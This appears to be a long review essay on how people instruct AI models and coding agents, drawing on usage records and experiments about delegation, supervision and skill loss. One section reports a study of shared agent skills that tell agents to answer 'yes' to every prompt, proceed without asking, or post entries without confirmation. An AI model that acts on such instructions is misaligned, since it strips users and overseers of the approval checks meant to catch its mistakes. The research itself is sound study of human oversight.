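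### When better models need more careful instructions

Before Anthropic advised users to write fewer rules, it had asked them to be more explicit. In its 2025 guide to the Claude 4 models, Anthropic explained that these models followed instructions more precisely than earlier ones, so users who were used to Claude adding things unprompted might now have to ask for them. For example, it suggested that users who wanted a full-featured analytics dashboard add a request for as many relevant features as possible to the prompt "Create an analytics dashboard".

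A similar change came with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Anthropic reported that earlier models had read instructions loosely or skipped parts of them, whereas Opus 4.7 took them literally, so old prompts could produce unexpected results. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Opus 4.7* advised people to reread their standing instructions, because the model might now follow phrases like "be brief" or "skip the obvious parts" more precisely. Opus 4.7 also searched the web and connected files less often than its predecessor unless users asked, so they had to name the source they wanted. By Anthropic's account, the later move from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 was easier. *Prompting Claude Opus 5* describes the newer model as working well with existing Opus 4.8 prompts.

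These reversals make sense if following instructions and inferring intent are separate abilities. A model can get better at doing exactly what a prompt says without getting better at inferring what the prompt leaves out. Faults in the prompt that earlier models ignored then begin to matter. Suppose the accountant once told Claude to "skip the obvious parts" of every report, and it never really did. A more literal model might treat the matched transactions as obvious and leave them out, and the accountant would lose their only chance to notice the strange supplier.

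OpenAI describes a related problem with GPT-6 Astra, which follows long instructions better than earlier models but can also be more sensitive to the contents of skills and other files. An unclear or conflicting line in one of these files may make it stop work early. OpenAI strongly recommends auditing them, so someone has to read old instructions and decide whether they still express what people want.

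People also have to keep relearning how a model distinguishes a question from a request, because a habit that worked with one model could easily produce the wrong result with the next. When users asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, "can you suggest some changes", it sometimes only made suggestions, even if they wanted it to change the code. For Fable 5, by contrast, Anthropic recommends instructing the model to report its findings and stop if the user is asking a question or thinking out loud. OpenAI offers developers using GPT-6 a prompt that makes the model treat "can you..." as an instruction to act.

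### Limits that somebody else wrote

Much of what an agent now reads comes from neither its user nor its developer. People share skills widely, and each can contain instructions about when to ask a person for approval. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, searched 1.53 million English-language skills from public GitHub repositories for instructions that loosen or tighten human control.

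Sanko and Tian used a classifier to find instructions that loosen or tighten control over the agent. They found at least one loosening instruction in 5.8% of skills and at least one tightening instruction in 16.9%. A typical loosening instruction has the agent run a command with an option that answers "yes" to every prompt, proceed without asking the user, or keep going until it has finished. Tightening instructions most often require the agent to wait for approval. On a hand-labelled sample, about 70% of the lines the classifier flagged as loosening really were, and it found 61% of the real ones, so they think 5.8% is more likely too low than too high.

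Most of these instructions just let a job run without interruption, so few are likely to be malicious. Telling an agent not to ask can be a good specification if somebody has thought about which actions are safe to leave to it. But 70.1% of the loosening instructions in the labelled sample applied unconditionally, when they could have been limited to, say, automated tests.

Anyone who installs a skill also adopts the limits its author set for the agent. For example, the accountant might download a month-end skill that tells the agent to post correcting entries without confirmation, which conflicts with the accountant's own ban on posting them. OpenAI suggests telling the model that the user's instructions take precedence over a skill's. That would resolve this conflict, but it wouldn't protect a user who had never thought to ban posting. To set limits well, people now have to check what others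 have already allowed as well as write their own rules.

### What to build and how to build it

Models need less instruction about method, so it matters how much of people's prompts used to be about method. Chakraborty and Steghöfer (2026), in *Prompts Blend Requirements and Solutions*, divide the content of a coding prompt into three parts: requirements (what the software should do, and how well), general solutions (such as the programming language or framework to use) and specific solutions (such as a function's name). They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 sort 359 opening prompts that developers had sent to ChatGPT in 2023, and reviewed the results themselves.

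In their coding prompts, developers in 2023 nearly always told the model both what they wanted and something about how to produce it. Of the 359 prompts in the sample, 290 were about coding. All 290 stated a requirement, and all but two also gave some guidance on how to build the software. All three parts appeared in 247 prompts, or 68.8% of the full sample.

A current agent can often choose the method itself. The accountant's second request names no programming language or technique for matching transactions, yet it is a much better specification than the first. If people are leaving out only what models can now supply, prompts from 2026 should contain fewer solutions than those from 2023 but just as many requirements. It would be more worrying if requirements were disappearing too. Chakraborty and Steghöfer have only the 2023 prompts, so they can't tell which is happening.

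The distinction can also mislead, because some choices that look like methods are requirements. A team may insist on a particular framework because its own staff will maintain the code, and an agent that picks a better one has not given them what they need. In that case, an instruction to use React, a popular framework for building web pages, conveys a decision that the model couldn't have made for them.

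In *The Prompt Triangle*, Chakraborty and Steghöfer (2026) plan a more direct study of how developers write prompts, in which 30 developers will each do three coding tasks with AI and one without. They predict that specific solutions will make up a growing share of prompts as a session goes on, and that more experienced programmers will include more of them. There are no results yet. If the first prediction holds, counting only opening prompts would miss much of the guidance people give about how to do a task.

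### Requirements that people don't know they have

Models still need to be told some requirements that people have trouble putting into words or haven't thought of. In Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), Shihipar sorts what a person knows about a task into four kinds. Each has a counterpart in the bank reconciliation.

| Kind | Meaning | Example from the reconciliation |
|---|---|---|
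| Known knowns | What the person tells the agent | Every bank line goes in one of four lists |
| Known unknowns | What the person knows is still undecided | Whether $500 is the right threshold for review |
| Unknown knowns | What seems too obvious to write down, but the person would recognise on sight | Two equal payments to the landlord are both correct |
| Unknown unknowns | What the person hasn't considered at all | A cheque that nobody has cashed for ten months may need attention |

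Models keep getting better at acting on the first kind. An agent can ask about the second and sometimes find the third in the files. The fourth is harder, but a model can sometimes help, for example by pointing out that accountants usually follow up old uncashed cheques. Shihipar asks Claude about such blind spots before starting work, and also uses rough prototypes, interviews and quizzes.

Shihipar calls Fable the first model with which the quality of the work is "bottlenecked by my ability to clarify its unknowns". Presumably, earlier models' own mistakes limited the work more often. This is the impression of one Anthropic employee writing about an Anthropic product, but it fits the results of Li and colleagues, whose agents passed far more tests when they had the client's full requirements. If Shihipar is right, the ability to clarify requirements is becoming more valuable, as Ma and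 colleagues expect.

More detail doesn't always help. Shihipar warns that if instructions are too specific, Claude will follow them even when it should change course, and if they are too vague, it will fall back on common industry practice that may not suit the task. To avoid both problems, people have to know which of their requirements are firm. Shihipar thinks the best users of coding agents know in detail what they want and also expect to have missed something.

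Shihipar thinks people can improve at this by working with Claude, and gives an example from editing the launch video for Fable. The picture looked muted, so Shihipar asked Claude for several versions with different color grading (adjustments to color and contrast), but didn't know what good grading looked like and couldn't choose between them. So Shihipar asked Claude to teach the basics first.

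The example shows that drafts alone don't always help people discover what they want. They were no use to Shihipar, who had no standard to judge them by and then got one from the same model whose work it would be used to judge. That probably does little harm when the standard is for the look of a video. But an accountant who learned only from the agent what a sound reconciliation looks like would have trouble noticing if the agent was wrong.

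## What usage records show

AI companies have records of how people instruct their models, covering far more people than researchers could recruit for an experiment. These records can show whether experienced users give better instructions and get better results. They are much weaker evidence that practice causes the difference, because people who have used a tool for a year differ from newcomers in many other ways.

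### Who decides what in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each transcript and answered fixed questions about it, and the researchers saw only totals for groups of users.

The model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and credited each to the user or to Claude, to find out who was directing the work. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) and about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

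So people still mostly state the task and decide when it is done themselves, and leave most of the method to the AI. The 70% may be somewhat too high, because the model can count only the decisions it detects. If the accountant's agent treats the second rent payment as a duplicate without saying so, Claude has in effect made a decision, but the transcript may contain nothing that looks like one. The figure is also an average over seven months, so it doesn't show whether people hand over more of the planning as models improve.

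People seem to be giving Claude Code bigger tasks. Anthropic estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27% between October and April, and by about 43% for sessions that built something new. Meanwhile, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. If the same people are moving on to harder work, then under Jahani and colleagues' equations they would not necessarily put less effort into their prompts as models improve. But the bigger tasks may have come from new users, and Anthropic calls its price estimates coarse.

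### Expertise and success

The model also rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user framed directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. The rating depends on the task, not the user's profession. One of Anthropic's examples of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but can spell out the rules a reconciliation script has to follow and spots the unusual case it gets wrong.

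A session counted as a "verified success" if the model judged that the user had achieved their goal and there was at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, finished code saved to the project, or the user confirming that the result was right. The researchers compared sessions that matched on kind of work, subject, month, estimated value and the user's broad type of occupation.

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
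|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Gave up after running into trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

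Most of the improvement is between novice and intermediate users, so a working grasp of the subject seems to bring most of the benefit. Anthropic cautions that the troubled sessions aren't quite comparable, because novices tend to get stuck on routine problems and experts on hard ones. But hard problems should make it harder for experts to recover, so this difference probably doesn't explain their advantage.

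Experts also got more work out of each prompt. Claude typically took about 5 actions per prompt in a novice's session and 12 in an expert's, and its output rose from about 600 words to 3,200. Much of this gap reflects differences in the work experts do and the models they use. With those differences, the month and the user's occupation controlled for, each step up the scale went with 9% more actions, or about 40% more over the four steps from novice to expert, compared with 140% in the raw figures.

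These results link specification to success, but they can't separate its effect from that of subject knowledge. Precise directions and requests for verification are parts of specifying a task, and both raised a user's expertise rating. Someone who knew the subject well but wrote careless instructions would have looked less expert. Anthropic concludes that domain expertise makes people effective, but the figures would look much the same if careful specification made them effective and knowledge only made specifying easier. Li and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that specification matters apart from subject knowledge, because it varied the agents' access to the client's requirements.

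A single request can also raise a user's ratings for both expertise and success. Asking Claude to run the tests makes the user look more expert, and a passing test counts as evidence of success. The looser measure avoids this problem because it requires no hard evidence, and novices still did worse on it. They failed to achieve even partial success in 23% of sessions, compared with 8% or 9% for users at intermediate level or above. But the same model judged expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert. In a better study, the grader would rate the opening request before knowing how the session ends, and the user's knowledge of the subject would be measured separately.

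In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%, a smaller gap than one might expect. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, perhaps because they have practice telling others what work should achieve. But managers may also be more likely to tell Claude that a result is right, which counts as evidence of success.

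Anthropic suggests that if the advantage of expertise shrinks over time, models are probably starting to supply the judgement that users now bring. Anyone who thinks people will soon have little left to specify would expect the advantage to shrink. The study compares expertise levels over the seven months as a whole and doesn't follow individuals, so it can't show whether the advantage is shrinking or whether novices become experts with practice.

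### Practice, selection and survivorship

*Anthropic Economic Index report: Learning curves* (Anthropic, March 2026) looks more directly at experience. It compares people who had signed up for Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, at least six months earlier with everyone else, using a week of conversations from February 2026. Claude judged whether each conversation succeeded.

The longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. They might have brought easier tasks, so Anthropic compared users within the same narrow kind of task, such as valuing a particular company. That reduced the gap to about 3 points. When Anthropic also controlled for the model, the type of use and the country, the gap was 4 points.

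People who had used Claude for longer were also less likely to hand it a task with a bare instruction and more likely to go back and forth with it. Their prompts needed almost one more year of schooling to understand for each extra year since they signed up. Anthropic had previously suggested that experienced users might hand over whole tasks more often, but these results made it doubt that.

People may well learn to use Claude by using it, but selection and survivorship could also explain the figures. People who signed up early may have been more technical to begin with, and of those who joined a year ago, the data include only the ones who kept using Claude.

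Survivorship alone can make experienced users look more skilled, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 100 people sign up. Half of them succeed in 80% of their conversations and half in 60%, and nobody improves. Their average is 70%. If 10 of the stronger users and 30 of the weaker ones quit within six months, the 60 who remain average 73%. They would beat a fresh group of newcomers by about 3 points, as much as in Anthropic's comparison within tasks. Comparing people on the same task doesn't remove this effect, because it depends on which people are left. Anthropic acknowledges both problems and hopes to separate them from learning as it collects more data.

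Averages over all users can also hide improvement by individual users. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the average schooling needed to understand a prompt on Claude.ai fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years. Many casual users had joined, and coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. These changes could have lowered the average even if every existing user was writing more sophisticated prompts than before.

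Averages can also combine groups that are changing in opposite directions. Šekrst and Karlić took a preliminary look at prompts associated with r/ChatGPT, a forum where people discuss prompting techniques, and found the opposite of the trend in their main sample. They suggest that ordinary users may be saying less while technical users spell out more. If so, an average over both groups would depend mostly on how many of each are in the sample.

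### Following the same people

Following individuals over time can separate learning from selection. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a chatbot attached to a search engine, between April and September 2024. They chose people who hadn't used it in the previous three months, so most were probably new. They compared the first 25% of the days each person used Copilot with the last 25%.

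Individual Copilot users changed very little. Their messages became 6% to 10% more complex, as measured by sentence length, and the share of tasks they completed rose by at most 2%. The changes among Copilot users as a whole were about three times as large, because new users arrived with different habits. The differences between heavy and light users were about ten times as large. People who went on to use Copilot heavily were already writing more complex messages and completing more tasks in their early conversations.

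On Copilot, people who joined later behaved more like heavy users, whereas on Claude.ai the newcomers were more casual. Early adopters therefore aren't always the most sophisticated users, and comparing people by sign-up date could exaggerate learning on Claude.ai and hide it on Copilot. This makes it risky to treat the gap between Anthropic's newer and older users as learning.

Copilot may also have given people less to learn than a coding agent does. Around half the requests were simple factual lookups, which need little specification, and nobody in the study had used it for more than six months. The measure of completion is also weak. Two human annotators agreed on only 62% of a test sample, and when the researchers checked "incomplete" conversations in a public dataset, they found that many contained no concrete task, including some where the user had only said "Hi". So the measure partly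 reflects whether people stated a task, and they barely improved by that standard too.

The public dataset was WildChat, which Zhu and colleagues also studied. They found that people who tried more varied phrasings early on kept using the service for longer. This is direct evidence of survivorship, since the long-term users already differed from other users before they had much experience. WildChat's users are also unusual as a group, and the kinds of task they brought most resembled those of Copilot's heaviest users.

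### The same task in a different product

People may also give different instructions because they have moved to a different product. Anthropic's June Economic Index report (2026) rated how much people left Claude to decide, on a scale from 1 to 5, and compared Claude Code with the chat and Cowork products. People left more to Claude in Claude Code for 26 of 31 kinds of output. About two-thirds of the overall difference came from people leaving more to Claude on the same tasks, and the rest from the mix of tasks.

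A typical chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, whereas a typical Claude Code session for the same task contained a single human prompt. Differences between models don't fully explain this gap, because Claude Code users still delegated more when both groups used Sonnet. Someone who moved from chat to Claude Code might therefore seem to have stopped giving instructions when they had only changed tools. The figures also don't show whether the single prompt contained a detailed brief or just a topic.

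### How supervision changes with experience

In Claude Code, experienced users let the agent do more without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without approving its individual actions in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work that Claude does in response to one prompt.)

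Anthropic sees this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the figures don't establish that experienced users catch as many errors as new users do. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. They may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

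Survivorship bias also affects these figures. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had to start about five a day. Those people may have been unusually comfortable with agents from the beginning. Claude Code also required approval by default, so some of the rise may reflect people finding the setting that turned it off.

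Interruptions are a small part of how people correct an agent. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 coding sessions that open-source developers chose to make public. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. In 45.7% of turns, they objected after it had stopped, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Because these later objections are about ten times as common, a rise of a few percentage points in interruptions is weak evidence of how closely people check the agent's work.

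Objections can also reflect either skill or a lack of it, since a user who objects may have checked the result carefully or may have left something important out of the request. Baumann and colleagues had a model sort sessions by the user's behaviour. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and corrects the agent's work in detail. "Vague requesters", who leave many decisions to the agent, were less common. However, these developers had volunteered to publish their sessions, and people who make vague requests may be less keen to share theirs.

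People specify some of what they want while the agent is working. When they interrupted Claude Code, the most common reason (32% of cases) was to correct it or supply missing technical context. When Claude stopped on its own, it did so to offer a choice of approaches in 35% of cases and to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

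Anthropic reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it, whereas Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely ask. Both can be true because people rarely interrupt. When an agent doesn't ask, the user has to notice from the plan or the finished work that the instructions left something out.

People seem to examine plans more closely than individual actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests for permission to act but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. Most actions are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that people are careless, although Anthropic thinks many approve by reflex. A plan shows how Claude has understood the task, so people can correct the specification before the work begins. For example, someone who sees that the agent plans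 to remove duplicate rent payments may remember to mention the second unit.

Anthropic published these figures to support a change of default. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in a mode where an automatic check replaces most requests for approval. Even before that, 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. The February figures describe a product with a different default, so a rise in unapproved actions after August would be weak evidence of how much people trust the agent.

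Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Both changes are consistent with Claude needing less correction. Fewer interventions also gave people less practice at correcting Claude in each session.

### Stating more and checking less

People can state their requirements well and still check the result poorly. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* reports that people clarified their goal in about half of the conversations studied and gave examples of good output in about 41%. They did both more often when Claude produced an artifact, such as a document or an app, but they checked the result less often.

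| What the user did | Change when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 points |
| Gave examples | +13.4 points |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 points |
| Checked facts | −3.7 points |
| Asked Claude to explain its reasoning | −3.1 points |

The differences in Anthropic's *AI fluency index* are between conversations, so they don't show that anyone's ability to check has declined. People may also have checked the results elsewhere, for example by running the app or asking a colleague. But the pattern is a good reason not to treat detailed instructions as evidence of careful supervision, since the accountant might spend half an hour writing the request and two minutes checking the lists that come back.

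In coding, people are accepting more work that the agent wrote alone. Baumann and colleagues found that the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that went into the project rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. In these sessions, 65% of what the agent wrote went into the project, compared with 56% when the person also wrote some of the code. The higher figure could be due to better instructions or less careful checking.

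The code written almost entirely by agents also introduced more security flaws. A scanning program found about 3.8 times as many per line as in code that people wrote themselves, and about 3.2 times as many as in code that people and agents wrote together. These may have been different kinds of projects, so the figures don't prove that people's involvement made the code safer. Security is a typical requirement that people expect but don't write down, and a program can appear to work without being secure. Users who check only whether the program does what they asked are likely to miss such flaws.

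Usage records show little about what people could do without the AI. Anthropic's June report linked a survey of about 9,700 Claude users to their usage records. Overall, 68% said they learned more with AI, and people who delegated whole tasks more often were about as likely to say so as everyone else. Anthropic notes that this doesn't rule out a loss of skill, because people were assessing themselves. The survey also excluded anyone with fewer than five recent sessions, so it probably missed many who had given up on Claude. Experiments that test people without the AI provide much better evidence.

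## Experiments on what people can do without the AI

Researchers can measure unaided performance by giving some people an AI, taking it away, and then testing everyone. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, did this with 52 developers who wrote Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. One was a timer that had to print each passing second while other functions ran. Everyone had written instructions and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked.

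Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The group that had used AI averaged 50%. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, says the other group averaged 67%, but the paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which implies about 65%. People with AI took about 23 minutes on the programs and people without it took about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). But four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second program, while everyone with AI finished.

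The gap was largest on debugging questions, which ask people to find and explain errors, and smallest on questions about what a piece of code does. Shen and Tamkin think people learned to debug by getting stuck. The typical person without AI ran into three errors while programming, compared with one in the AI group. Some of those errors came from misunderstanding Trio, so people had to learn how it worked to fix them.

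The researchers watched recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or verify their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
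| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the twelve in the last three about 69%, slightly better than people who had no AI. People chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more able or more curious to begin with, so the difference doesn't show that asking for explanations prevents the loss. If they were the stronger half of the group, they should have beaten the no-AI average by more than they did, so even they may have learned less than they would have without the assistant.

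Nobody knew Trio beforehand, so this experiment tests whether people fail to learn a skill, rather than whether they lose one. The session took about an hour, and nobody took the quiz again later. Participants earned a flat fee and were told to work as fast as possible, so they had less reason to learn Trio than a developer who would need it again next week. Of the five parts of specifying a task, the quiz is mainly relevant to checking, because Shen and Tamkin chose questions about what people need to supervise AI-written code and left out questions that required writing code.

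### Finding errors in code the model wrote

Besides general skill, people who supervise an AI need to understand the particular thing it has made. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured this understanding with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each person wrote one short Java program by hand, produced another with the chat model Qwen3-32B, and only read a description of what a third should do.

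The researchers then planted small errors in the code, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and asked participants to find them. Each of the participant's own programs had four errors, and a ready-made version of the third program had five. Participants hadn't known about this test beforehand, so they had no reason to study their code unusually closely. They could read the task description while they searched.

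| The code | Errors found | Time per error found | Share of marked lines that were actually fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 37 seconds | 2.4% |
| Produced with the model | 80% | 60 seconds | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 109 seconds | 12.7% |

People therefore partly understood the code they had produced with a model. When Oertel and colleagues allowed for differences between people and tasks, people took 22% less time per error in their own code than in code they had produced with the model (p = 0.043), and 52% less in code they had produced with the model than in code they had never seen (p < 0.001). The first difference is less certain than the second.

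The model saved people about ten minutes of programming and added about 30 seconds to their search for errors. But they missed 20% of the errors in the model's code, compared with 11.5% in their own, and in real work a missed error can waste far more than ten minutes.

Part of the advantage of handwritten code came from memory. Participants said they spotted 59% of the errors they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% of the errors they found in the model's code. The experiment took place in one session, so the advantage might shrink over months as people forget what they wrote. But it might grow with larger programs, as several participants expected.

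Strictly speaking, this experiment tests neither deskilling nor non-acquisition, because participants could program in Java before and after and lacked only knowledge of one program. It tests checking more directly than the Trio quiz, because participants had to compare code with a description of what it should do. For people who use coding agents, the third row may be the better guide, because these participants at least had to ask for the code, read the replies and fit the pieces together, whereas agents now write more than 99% of the code in over half of the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied.

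Each participant's two programs had passed the researchers' tests before the search for errors began, so passing did not show how well people understood them. People also did not make up for weaker understanding by testing the model's code more. Ten admitted they had checked it only superficially, and one described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done".

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web version of a modified tic-tac-toe. Half had an agent that edited their files directly. The other half had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets of code, so these students had to write the program themselves. The students didn't know they would be asked about their code afterwards.

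Students who used the agent built more accurate websites but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. Students who knew more about web programming built better websites with the chatbot, but with the agent everyone's website was about equally good, and differences in knowledge showed up only in the answers to the questions.

The students then had to add features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The agent's users did slightly better, if anything, because they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, the agent's users did worse. This comparison is weaker evidence because the agent influenced who had a good first version, so the groups were no longer random. But it suggests that weak understanding can go unnoticed, because good code from the agent can help a person with the next task too.

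### Two days later

Most of these experiments stop at the end of the session. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) followed 55 computing students for 48 hours. The students, most of them beginners, had half an hour to complete three short functions in C, using either ChatGPT or Google search with its AI features switched off.

| | With ChatGPT | With web search only |
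|---|---|---|
| Score on the programming tasks | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Recall quiz, same day | 41% | 53% |
| Recall quiz, 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |
| Accurately recalled a line of their own code, same day | 48% | 85% |
| Accurately recalled a line of their own code, 48 hours later | 45% | 65% |

The gap on the recall quiz was just as wide after two days, and the two groups forgot at about the same rate. The ChatGPT users seem to have taken in less to begin with, as one would expect from non-acquisition. They also spent less time on the tasks, about 16 minutes compared with 24, which could account for much of the difference.

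Being unable to recall a line of C matters little in itself, and the students who remembered one had usually typed it. The full quiz is more informative because it asked about general programming concepts, how the submitted code worked, and how it handled edge cases. A person who doesn't know what their program does in an unusual case can't check whether it does the right thing. The quiz doesn't show whether the students could have thought of those cases themselves, because the instructions already specified what each function had to do.

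Not every study of beginners finds this loss. In an earlier experiment cited by Bergh and colleagues, AI help improved novices' Python programming and made no significant difference to what they retained, either immediately or a week later.

### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether a few minutes of AI help affects how hard people try afterwards. They recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments, two with fractions and one with reading comprehension. In each experiment, some participants worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The AI had been given each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems to do alone. They could skip any problem,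 and their pay didn't depend on right answers.

| Experiment | Solved alone, after using AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people in the AI group could qualify by copying the AI's answers, so more of the weakest participants stayed in that group. The second version fixed this by testing people before they could use the AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping in that version could be due to chance (p = 0.24).

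In the second version, 61% of the AI group said they had used it mainly to get answers, and these people solved 65% of the final problems. People who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI. The few who had the AI but ignored it scored highest, at 89%. Ignoring the AI wouldn't have taught them fractions, so they were probably more skilled or more determined from the start, even though the three easy problems at the beginning hadn't shown it. The people who asked for hints could also have differed from the start from those who asked for answers.

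Another experiment, which used logic puzzles, has this problem throughout. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had chosen to ask for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, while those who hadn't asked solved 3.86. The experiment does show that assisted scores can be badly misleading, since people's scores with the AI systematically overestimated how well they did alone afterwards.

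In Liu and colleagues' experiments, people without the AI got more practice just before the test, and people with it may have become less willing to make an effort. Both explanations are more plausible than deskilling, because most adults learned fractions long ago and wouldn't forget them in ten minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder. They tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or builds up with daily use.

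A proper test of deskilling would study people who already had a skill and then went months without practising it. None of the experiments in this section does that. The best-known evidence comes from an observational study, in which doctors became worse at spotting precancerous growths in colonoscopies after three months with an AI tool.

If the loss of persistence is real, it would matter most for checking. Someone who skips a fraction problem knows they have skipped it, but if the accountant stops reading supplier names halfway down the "matched" list, the reconciliation still looks finished. However, the accountant has more at stake than an online volunteer on flat pay, which may be enough to keep them reading.

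### Help that makes people do the work

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that the form of the help matters, because the researchers decided which kind of help each student got. The study involved nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. One group practised maths with textbooks and notes. A second used GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4. The third used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had input from teachers and instructions to give hints instead of answers. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took up four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023 and covered about 15% of the semester's maths.

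*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that students' practice results improved by 48% with GPT Base and by 127% with GPT Tutor. When students then worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than those who had never had AI. Bastani and colleagues think these students had used GPT Base as a "crutch" during practice.

GPT Tutor's safeguards removed most of this loss, but its students, who had more than doubled their practice results, still did no better without the AI than classmates who had practiced with a textbook. A teacher who looked only at the practice results would have thought both AI groups were learning far more than they were.

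This is another case of people not acquiring a skill, measured within a single semester. The skill is problem solving, which isn't one of the five parts of specifying a task, though checking often involves it. Both groups used the same language model, so using one doesn't necessarily cause the shortfall.

Other trials find that people can learn more with AI than without. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to get maths hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group with no help, but the difference between the ChatGPT and tutor groups wasn't significant.

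The review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which 968 people practised communicating with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a very large gain, on most of the qualities measured. The person did the task and the AI commented, which is the reverse of how people usually work with a coding agent.

According to the review, the trials haven't quite established that people learn what they do themselves and don't learn what the AI does for them, though that seems a natural conclusion. Researchers assigned people to one interface or another, but they didn't control, and mostly couldn't observe, how much thinking each person did. A student can ignore a tutor's hints, and a student with an unrestricted chatbot can work through the problem before asking for the answer.

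### What customer support workers kept

Some workers do keep what they learn with AI, even when its purpose is to help them finish the job. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer support workers as they gradually gained access to an AI assistant that suggested what to say to customers. With it, they resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers gained the most. The most skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little.

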